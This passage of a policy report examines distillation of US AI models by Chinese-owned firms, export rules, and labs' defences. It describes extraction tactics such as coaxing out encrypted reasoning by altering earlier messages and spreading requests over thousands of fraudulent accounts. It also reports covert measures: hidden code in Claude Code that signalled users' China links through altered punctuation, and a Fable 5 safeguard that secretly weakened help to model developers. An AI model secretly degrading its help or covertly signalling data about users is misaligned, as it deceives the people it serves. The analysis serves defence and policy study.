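The June letter could still influence how labs behave. Commerce's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter. Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

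### Blacklists and sanctions

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Section 1260H list of companies the Pentagon says are tied to China's military. The list is the basis for limits on what the Pentagon may buy, which Just Security says begin to take effect in 2026 and 2027. It does not limit what US companies may sell to listed companies or their subsidiaries, although it may make some sellers more cautious.

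Sellers need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. To list a company, Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. That is much less proof than a lab would need in court. A Just Security article calls for Commerce to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for distillation.

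Listing these companies would make it harder for them to buy chips, but they could still use an API if remote access is not an export, as Commerce's older opinions hold. Just Security also points out that listed Chinese companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Commerce wrote a rule that would automatically cover subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

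In November 2026 Commerce added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to its export blacklist, along with six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the reason was suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not distillation. Alibaba told Caixin that Apex had never transferred any chips subject to US export controls.

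Blocking sanctions from the Treasury would have a much clearer effect on API sales. US companies generally may not provide services to a blocked company or to any company in which blocked owners hold 50% or more. If the Treasury blocked the Shenzhen group that owns 70% of Straits Parcel, OpenAI and Google would have to stop serving Straits Parcel too. The Treasury's rule also covers chains of ownership, such as two successive 60% stakes, because each majority-owned company counts as blocked itself. Unlike Anthropic's rule, it wouldn't automatically cover a company that the group controlled with less than half the shares.

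Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning individuals and the operators of fraudulent accounts, with full blocking as a last resort. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. His statement was a threat, not an order, and a subsidiary that buys access openly doesn't clearly fit his description.

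### Measures proposed in 2026

The White House set out its position in April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill on distillation (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*) by a vote of 43 to 0 (*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS). A Senate bill followed in August (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). A milder proposal from October relies on NIST, the government's standards agency (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

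| Measure | What it does or would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Treats foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat | White House issued it on April 23 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Orders an assessment and a public list of attackers; authorises Entity List placement and sanctions | House committee approved it in April; apparently no floor vote since |
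| BLADE Act | Orders a public list of distillers; directs Commerce and the Treasury to impose export controls and sanctions on them | Senators introduced it in August |
| NIST bill | Orders federal guidance on distillation attacks | Sponsors presented it in October |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items | Pending in June |

Of the two bills with penalties, the House bill would allow the government to impose sanctions, while the BLADE Act would require Commerce and the Treasury to act against everyone on the list. Both would punish distillation after it happens, and neither bill's summary mentions a general ban on selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

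The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill in principle but criticises its definition of model extraction, which depends heavily on breaches of terms of service. A lab could therefore widen the range of sanctionable conduct by rewriting its contract. The same act, such as passing answers to another company that trains on them, could also count as extraction from one lab's model but not from another's.

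### Whether to restrict access by capability or ownership

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to bar Chinese companies from the most advanced models wherever they log in, according to The Next Web. The ban would depend on both the model's capability and the customer's ownership. The main argument for it is that it would apply before any copying happened, whereas a lab that sues afterwards may recover little money and can't undo the training of the other company's model.

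US chip rules already take ownership into account. Since 2023, chips that need a licence for China have also needed one when they go to subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries (Quartz, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence to get an advanced Nvidia chip but not to buy a million answers from a model that runs on such chips.

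The June order showed how a poorly targeted restriction can harm allies and ordinary customers. It covered British hospitals as well as Chinese-owned companies, and Americans lost access too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models set back allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic had no time to prepare, but with several months' notice, labs could check who owns their business customers and avoid restricting most of them. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so that developers would know which ones need a licence.

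An ownership rule would do less harm to allied companies, but it would exclude many Chinese-owned companies that have no interest in building models. It would also be hard to enforce. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 under chip rules that already covered Chinese-owned buyers abroad, but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Model answers are harder to track than chips because they leave no shipping records, and a distiller could collect all it needed in far less time than that case took.

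A legal ban would give sellers a stronger reason to check their customers. When a Chinese-owned company gets around Anthropic's rule through a cloud provider today, it breaks a contract, and the provider may lose nothing. Under US export law, a company that sells without a required licence can face civil penalties even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules.

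## The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

US law mostly lets AI labs decide whether to serve Chinese-owned customers abroad. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Both labs confirmed it. OpenAI defended the sales by citing its safeguards. It also disclosed that it had suspended users linked to Alibaba a month earlier because it suspected distillation.

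### What OpenAI and Google confirmed

Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, Baidu runs a search engine, and Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. All three also develop language models, so they are both customers and competitors of the labs. They already have models they could train on GPT's answers, whereas Straits Parcel's imaginary parent would have to enter the AI business before it had much use for that data.

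Neither lab appears to have disclosed the subsidiaries' names, which models they bought or how they used them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* describes customers in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. Any customers in Hong Kong are presumably Google's, since OpenAI doesn't support the city. It would help to know what the subsidiaries do, because a shopping app that translates product descriptions poses much less risk than an office of AI researchers.

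Chinese groups hire AI researchers in Singapore. They offer people with doctorates in AI $150,000 to $273,000 a year, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). An executive at Bright Data, a web-scraping company, told Ang that some of his Chinese customers' researchers can't leave China without telling the government, so those companies need a Singapore office with local staff. A subsidiary with its own researchers could train a student model without sending any of the teacher model's answers to China.

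### Why OpenAI and Google sell to them

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it serves Chinese-owned companies only in places where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Summaries of the statement differ on whether it mentioned distillation. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) refers only to misuse. According to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), OpenAI serves these companies where it can monitor compliance and detect attempts at distillation.

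OpenAI can inspect requests from any country in the same way, so the advantage of Singapore may be that the customer is a registered company that OpenAI can identify by its name and bank account and sue in local courts. OpenAI would find it much harder to identify or sue an anonymous user in Shenzhen.

OpenAI also objects in principle to deciding access by nationality alone, and it has commercial reasons to serve these customers. It opened a regional office in Singapore in 2024, and in May 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) to the country's AI industry, as Ang reports. If it refused every Chinese-owned company, it would lose some of the largest potential customers in the region. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have said how much it earns from the three groups.

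Google defended its AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries by pointing to its ban on distillation and to "strong protections", according to *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026).

Google's admission that borders do little to stop determined users could support either side. If a determined Chinese developer can get Gemini's answers anyway, refusing its Singapore subsidiary may do little except turn away a paying customer that uses its real name. But if location is such a weak barrier, Google's safeguards have to rest on monitoring, and a ban in a usage policy doesn't detect violations.

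### Why Anthropic and Chris McGuire would refuse them

Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, because it believes Chinese law could force them to cooperate with the state. A dispute over Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, gives this argument some support. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal, even though Manus was legally a Singapore company.

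China's government can therefore put pressure on a company through its remaining ties to China. But Manus still had operations in China, and Beijing was trying to undo a takeover rather than obtain a US model's answers, so the case doesn't show that the government would order a Tencent subsidiary to hand over its exchanges with GPT. A corporate group that wanted the data for its own models wouldn't need such an order.

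Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official who wants to keep the most advanced models from Chinese companies everywhere, bases his argument on the competition between the US and China. He considers export controls the most effective way to slow China's progress in AI and complains that the White House talks about outperforming China without using them. The ban he wants would also stop uses that no distillation safeguard addresses. For example, a Chinese developer could ask a US model to find bugs in its training software and benefit without training on the answers.

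The main weakness of a ban is that banned customers may return under false identities. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Anthropic acknowledged its own rule was hard to enforce, and a week before the Financial Times report the company had announced measures to close loopholes. In June it had told Congress that Alibaba used Claude through about 25,000 false accounts. Anthropic refused Alibaba and says Alibaba copied Claude anyway, while OpenAI served an Alibaba subsidiary and came to suspect users linked to the group. It's impossible to tell which policy better limited any copying, because OpenAI has not said how much it found.

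An open sale at least lets the lab monitor a known customer, which would lose a useful service if it were caught copying. But ordinary business traffic can also hide copying. Suppose a shopping company sends GPT 200,000 customer questions a day. If someone there collected another 150,000 answers, about as many as in DeepSeek's campaign against Claude, over 30 days, the company's traffic would rise by only 2.5%. That increase would probably stay under a volume limit, so OpenAI would have to look at what the requests contain.

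### OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-linked users

OpenAI suspended API access for the Alibaba-linked users in June 2026 and reported the suspected distillation to the US government. It disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Baidu declined to comment.

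OpenAI described the suspended customers only as users affiliated with Alibaba. They may have included the Singapore subsidiary that OpenAI was openly supplying, or they may have been employees with separate accounts, possibly under false names. If the subsidiary was among them, the suspension is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards can detect copying by a customer it has approved. Otherwise, it shows only that OpenAI can find some disguised accounts.

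OpenAI has not explained what made it suspicious. It may have noticed repetitive requests, attempts to obtain reasoning traces or accounts acting together, or it may have received a tip. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three labs had been sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, since at least April. Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba to Congress in the same month as OpenAI's suspension, but neither lab has publicly connected the two.

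OpenAI hasn't said when the suspicious activity began, so it is also unclear how quickly the company acted. A customer on its highest published usage tier could make a million requests in little more than an hour, so even a suspension on the first day might come too late. If the copier collected answers slowly to avoid attention, it might have had months to do so before the suspension.

The suspension covered only the API. In their September 2026 advisory, the three US agencies say Chinese developers also buy the labs' premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. OpenAI has not said whether it closed any ChatGPT accounts linked to Alibaba, or whether it later restored the API access.

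OpenAI has been much more open about another case. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, explains what the operators were after and attributes the core of the campaign to people at Moonshot. In the Alibaba case, the public knows only the group's name, the month and the suspicion.

### What followed for Alibaba

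In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) listed Alibaba among six Chinese developers and alleged that it had used distillation on an industrial scale to improve its Qwen models. Baidu and Tencent are not among the six. They may have behaved better as customers, or the agencies may just have had less evidence against them.

It is not public whether OpenAI's June report contributed to the advisory. Since then, the only US penalty on an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore seems to be the November blacklisting of Apex Enterprise Solutions over chips.

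The government's view of the June case might depend on its scale. Axios reported in July that the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but treated industrial-scale distillation as theft if it involved fraudulent accounts, evasive methods or breaches of a US company's terms. Distillation by a subsidiary using its real name could therefore still count as theft if it breached those terms on an industrial scale. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much data the Alibaba-linked users collected.

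Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the Section 1260H list. It calls the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard under which judges overturn agency decisions that ignore important evidence or lack a reasoned explanation. In similar lawsuits, the phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its place on an earlier version of the list, but the drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025.

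The lawsuit has little direct bearing on the sales. The list concerns ties to China's military, so a win for Alibaba would not clear it of distillation, and OpenAI would remain free to refuse to sell to it. A loss wouldn't make the sales illegal, though it could make them more embarrassing for the labs.

### The ByteDance case of 2023

OpenAI had faced a similar problem in December 2023 with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Verge reported, based on internal documents, that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API to develop its own language model, including for training and evaluation, and that employees had discussed how to conceal this. OpenAI then suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, and described the company's use of its API as minimal.

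ByteDance replied that it had a licence from Microsoft to use the GPT models and that it built them into products outside China. It acknowledged that engineers had used GPT-generated data early in developing its own model, but said it had removed that data from its training set around mid-2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

Like Alibaba now, ByteDance was both a customer and a competitor, and it had a legitimate use for the models alongside the disputed one. The evidence was better in 2023 because The Verge had internal ByteDance documents describing how the company used the answers, which a lab can't see from its own records. No comparable evidence has emerged about Alibaba's use of GPT. OpenAI does seem to have improved its detection since then. In 2023 it suspended ByteDance's account after a journalist's investigation, but in 2026 it had already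 acted when the Financial Times contacted it.

Other developers besides ByteDance have trained on a closed model's answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the practice a grey area and acknowledges that the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models partly from closed ones. It also says that Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI. When Musk was asked about this during his court case against OpenAI, he began his answer with "Generally AI companies distill". A Chinese customer could fairly ask whether OpenAI enforces its ban as strictly against American companies.

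### Changes of policy by December 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that technology could solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). This view fits the company's sales policy, since a lab that trusts its technical protections has less reason to consider who owns a customer. Brockman also said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

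OpenAI has tightened its rules for all customers. Its new Usage Policies, in force since November 20, forbid using its models or their output to create training data, write practice tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that the ban applies even when a customer does this for someone else and trains no model itself. Straits Parcel would now clearly be breaking OpenAI's rules if it collected answers so that its parent could train a rival chatbot.

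The approval rule for resellers took effect on the same day. Companies that only build a model into their own app don't need approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A Singapore cloud company owned by Alibaba would therefore need OpenAI's approval to resell GPT to its customers, but a shopping app owned by the same group could use GPT without it.

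OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, also published on November 20, describes how the company screens individual requests and investigates coordinated campaigns. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These figures mostly reflect large networks of accounts, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats a subsidiary with one account in its own name. The newspaper's summary mentions DeepSeek and Moonshot but not Alibaba. OpenAI plans to publish a report on another campaign it recently disrupted.

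Anthropic has kept its ownership rule and strengthened its technical defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic evidently still needed such defences despite refusing Chinese-owned customers. Google doesn't appear to have changed its position on the Singapore subsidiaries.

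The US government tightened its controls on Singapore in November, but only for hardware. Companies there and in four other countries now need US licences for advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Garekar (2026) reports in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that Washington also put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of diverting chips to China.

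### What OpenAI's condition involves

OpenAI has published few details of how its condition works for a particular customer.

| Step | What is public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies | Its criteria, and how many it has refused |
| Checks before access | OpenAI reviews services that resell direct access, whoever owns them | Whether a Chinese-owned company that uses the models itself must pass any test |
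| Monitoring | OpenAI screens requests and looks for linked accounts | Whether Chinese-owned customers get closer attention |
| Audits | No known audit of a Chinese-owned customer | Whether OpenAI has ever asked to see a customer's training data |
| Suspension | OpenAI acted on suspected distillation in June 2026 | How much evidence it requires |
| After suspension | OpenAI told the US government | Whether the users got their access back, and what happened to the answers |

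Google has disclosed even less about how it handles the three groups, and it doesn't appear to have announced suspending any Chinese-owned customer in Singapore.

The labs have a good reason to keep some of this secret. If OpenAI published the number of suspicious requests that leads to a suspension, someone copying its models could stay just below it. But OpenAI could, without helping anyone avoid detection, say whether it audits these customers or requires them to keep its models' answers away from colleagues who build models. It could also publish how often it blocks legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document left this out, while Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1%.

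## The technical protections and how they work

Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers, but it has published much more than OpenAI or Google about how safeguards against distillation work. The labs check who opens each account and how much traffic the account sends. They also screen requests for signs of distillation, look for accounts that work together, and withhold part of what their models write.

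### Identity and ownership checks

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic may ask for this when a customer wants certain capabilities, or as a routine check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company bans accounts that fail a check it ordered because it suspected resale or use from China.

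OpenAI asks businesses for similar details and may compare them with official registration or tax records, according to its *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may also ask what the company does and run a compliance or risk screening. When OpenAI checks a person's identity, that person can verify only one account or organisation, so a copier who wants hundreds of verified accounts needs hundreds of people with genuine documents. But a customer who fails verification keeps its existing access, so the check protects particular products and models rather than the whole API.

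These checks establish that a company exists, but not who owns it. Neither lab's list of required documents mentions shareholder records. A lab could use the registration number to look up the direct shareholders of Straits Parcel, the imaginary Singapore subsidiary, and would find its parent in Shenzhen. If the parent held its stake through companies in places with secret registers, the lab would have to ask for more documents and trust what it received.

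Honest customers lose some privacy and sometimes access. TechRadar reports that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their data, although Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds the verification images and that it doesn't train models on them. Without verification in 2025, OpenAI's smaller API customers couldn't use its o3 and o4-mini models, and larger ones couldn't see summaries of the models' reasoning, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. In another thread, *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a customer who had failed verification learned they couldn't try again. OpenAI now says some customers may get retries or appeals, but it doesn't explain individual decisions.

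### The hidden check in Claude Code

Software on a customer's computer can look for signs of where the customer is working, which a passport doesn't show. In mid-2026, users discovered that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on the customer's computer, contained undisclosed code that looked for links to China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the code checked whether the computer was set to the Shanghai or Ürümqi time zone and whether requests travelled through an address associated with China or a Chinese AI lab. It then sent the result to Anthropic through tiny changes to the punctuation and date format in a routine line of text.

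Schmalbach reports in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the code acted only when Claude Code sent requests through an address other than Anthropic's, such as a company's gateway or a reseller. It would therefore have missed an engineer at a Singapore subsidiary who connected directly from a computer set to Singapore time.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the feature an experiment from March meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said Anthropic had since built stronger protections and was removing the feature. The code had been in the product since at least April, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the US export order of June 12 may have prompted the check.

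The safeguard collected little information, and the user who exposed it argued that skilled attackers could easily avoid it. It damaged trust more than the limited data collection might suggest, because Claude Code can read developers' files and run commands, so users need to know what the tool does. Malwarebytes reports that Alibaba banned Claude Code, although Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba from using it.

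### Usage limits

Labs cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. The caps prevent server overload and slow down anyone collecting answers through a single account. Large customers need high limits, though, so the caps hardly slow someone copying a model through a top-tier account.

A copier can also spread its requests across many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. If each account sent just 50 requests a day, the network would collect a million answers daily without any account having unusually high traffic.

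NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that labs watch for unusual usage as well as high usage. Examples are an account that reaches its maximum usage as soon as it opens, and a subscription with far more traffic than one person could generate, which suggests that a team is sharing it. A start-up whose app suddenly becomes popular can show the same patterns, so a lab that suspended every such account would lose some of its fastest-growing customers.

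### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

Labs screen customers' requests using classifiers, models that sort requests into categories such as "ordinary" and "likely distillation". Anthropic has several, including one that looks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. OpenAI also screens individual requests, and Google says its systems recognised in real time a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

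WinBuzzer (2026) reports that, as a milder response, Anthropic also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests to Claude Fable 5 that its classifiers flagged as distillation. Someone trying to copy Fable 5 then gets answers from a weaker model, and a customer flagged by mistake still gets a usable answer.

It is hard to avoid flagging honest customers because they make the same kinds of requests as copiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists several ways to extract a model's abilities and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, a copier may ask a model to grade answers and explain the grades, and so may a company that sells exam practice to schools.

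Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when distillers are rare. Suppose that a lab has one million accounts, of which 5,000 distil its model, and that its classifier catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 4,750 distillers and 9,950 innocent accounts, or 14,700 in all. Only about 32% of the flagged accounts are guilty. In symbols, with D for "distils" and F for "flagged":

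$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.005}{0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.995} \approx 0.32$$

Catching more distillers would barely help. If the classifier caught all 5,000, the guilty share of flagged accounts would rise only to 33%. The lab needs fewer false alarms. For 90% of flagged accounts to be guilty, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of innocent accounts.

Labs may also measure errors per request rather than per account. Anthropic's rate is under 0.1% of legitimate requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one. A lab can reasonably refuse or reroute a request because of one flag, but it needs more evidence before it bans an account.

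### Linking accounts

Anthropic gets some of that evidence by comparing accounts' internet addresses, payment methods, request timing and the technical data attached to requests. It noticed, for instance, that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Because a reseller can quickly replace a banned account, Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together.

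Linking accounts helps with the base-rate problem because it lets the lab use the classifier on a group where distillers are common. Suppose the lab finds 1,000 accounts that share payment details with known distillers, and half of them are distilling too. The same classifier would flag 475 of the 500 distillers and only 5 of the other 500 accounts, so 99% of the flagged accounts would be distillers.

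A lab can also judge a group of accounts as a whole. If it acted only when the classifier flagged at least three accounts in a group of ten, and the classifier's errors were independent, it would wrongly act against about one innocent group in 8,800 and almost never miss a group of ten distillers. Anthropic gives a similar reason for looking at many accounts together: a request for expert data analysis looks harmless by itself, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

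In practice, the errors would be correlated. Ten employees testing their company's chatbot share a network and a company card and send nearly identical requests, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one of them would probably flag the rest. Linking accounts also puts a reseller's ordinary users at risk, because their requests reach the lab through the same accounts as a distiller's. If the lab bans those accounts, the ordinary users lose access too.

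### Customers whose data the lab doesn't keep

A lab has to store requests to find patterns over time. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the lab doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but if the lab becomes suspicious a week later, it can't read what the customer asked. It would presumably still have billing records and request counts, which show how much the customer used the model but not what for.

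Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default required that requests and answers for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, be stored for 30 days, even when customers reach them through a cloud provider, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its other models remain available without storage. On Amazon Bedrock, the data stays with Amazon, but AWS requires customers of certain models to let it share data with the model's developer.

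A thirty-day retention period may be too short to expose someone who copies a model slowly. If they collected 150,000 answers evenly over six months, only about 25,000 would be in storage at any time, unless Anthropic's systems had flagged the material and kept it longer.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to the storage rule, so Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems analyse them. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that while Anthropic introduces the system, eligible customers may use the Fable models for their own internal work with no records stored. The real-time classifiers still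 check their traffic.

This arrangement suits a bank that wants to know if a thief is using its account. It is less suited to catching distillation by the customer itself, because the alert would go to the company under suspicion. Anthropic's examples of what the system looks for include cyberattacks, biological misuse and stolen credentials, but not distillation.

OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether any Chinese-owned customer has such an arrangement or a zero-retention contract. Either would make it harder for OpenAI to monitor that customer for misuse.

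### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

The labs also limit what a copier can learn from each answer. They usually hide the model's reasoning trace, and Anthropic and Google give customers a summary instead. A summary contains much less detail about the individual steps that a copier could use to train a student model, but honest developers lose that detail too. If a company's AI agent deletes the wrong file, the developer can't read the full reasoning to find out why.

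Hiding the reasoning complicates long conversations. A customer's software often sends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, because the model doesn't retain it between messages. If the reasoning were missing, the model would have to work through the problem again. Anthropic therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The customer can't read the block but can return it with the next message for Claude to use.

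Google does much the same with Gemini. Google's *Thought Signatures* tells developers to return the encrypted reasoning exactly as they received it. With the Gemini 3 models, the API rejects requests that omit the encrypted reasoning while the model is using outside tools.

Encryption stops the customer from reading the reasoning directly, but the model must still be able to use it and could be induced to repeat it. Anthropic reports that several Chinese developers obtained Claude's hidden reasoning despite the encryption.

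### Preserved thinking

Anthropic responded by introducing a further check with Claude Fable 5.1 at the end of August 2026. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers had often altered earlier parts of a conversation to get at the reasoning. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error. Customers can choose to have it discard the block instead, and Claude then answers without seeing that reasoning.

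On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts opened since August 31, because Anthropic found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, it applies to every API account. A copier with an older account can therefore avoid the check on four of the six models.

Anthropic also limits where a thinking block works. According to its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. This prevents a copier from taking a stronger model's reasoning to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier can't simply reuse the same blocks in another.

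The check also affects honest developers. For example, a travel company's booking assistant might shorten old messages during a long conversation to save money, or add a new tool halfway through, and either change can now cause an error. The company can discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then write considerably more text, which the company pays for. Anthropic has added its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools, so the lasting burden is mostly the work of rewriting software. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

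Access through an intermediary can weaken the check. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, tells developers that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

### Altered answers

Instead of blocking a suspected copier, a lab can send it subtly worse answers. A blocked copier knows immediately and can switch to another account, but one that receives worse answers may not find out until it has trained a model on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend sending worse answers when a lab suspects malicious distillation. Google uses real-time defences intended to degrade the student model's performance, according to TechInformed, but it doesn't appear to have explained how they work. Researchers have also tested ways to alter text so that it harms a student model trained on it, and to watermark text so that the student model can be identified.

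Secretly changing answers is risky when the lab isn't sure who it is dealing with. In the base-rate example, a lab that altered the answers for every flagged account would give worse answers to 9,950 innocent customers, about twice the number of distillers it caught. Those customers could complain about a refusal, but they may build products on subtly worse answers. The agencies also say that Chinese developers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the best-equipped distillers may notice before honest customers do.

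Anthropic met strong objections to a related, hidden measure when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Accounts differ on what the measure did. WinBuzzer reports that Fable 5 could alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation of the model, the distillation safeguard was visible, and the hidden measure limited Claude's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic's own announcement supports The Context's account, because in it the company promised to make the safeguards "for frontier LLM development visible". Anthropic said that it would from then on visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

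A company building its own model could have been affected by the hidden measure without copying Claude. For instance, it might have asked for help with its training software and received deliberately weaker advice. The visible version still denies the company Fable's help, but the company can take the question elsewhere.

### Sharing indicators between companies

A distiller banned by one lab can try another, so the labs share some of what they find. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* makes clear that the agreement is voluntary. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to counter distillation.

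The Forum doesn't appear to have published what its members exchange about distillers. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities, which could include internet addresses or details of a reseller's systems. If Anthropic shared the addresses of a network it had banned, OpenAI could look for them among its own customers. Like linking accounts within one lab, this would direct attention to a group in which distillers are common. In some cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic confirm which developer was behind a campaign.

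Cloud providers are important because the networks spread their accounts across several platforms, so each company sees only part of the traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud providers and the services that pass on requests compare activity to find campaigns that none of them could recognise alone.

When labs share indicators, a company wrongly flagged by OpenAI could face extra checks at Google and Anthropic without knowing why. This risk is smaller if the labs treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

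### Known customers and disguised ones

Many of these protections do little to stop a Chinese-owned company that openly buys access in Singapore from distilling a model. The table compares such a company with a copier that hides its identity by using false accounts or a reseller.

| Protection | Company using its own name | Disguised copier |
|---|---|---|
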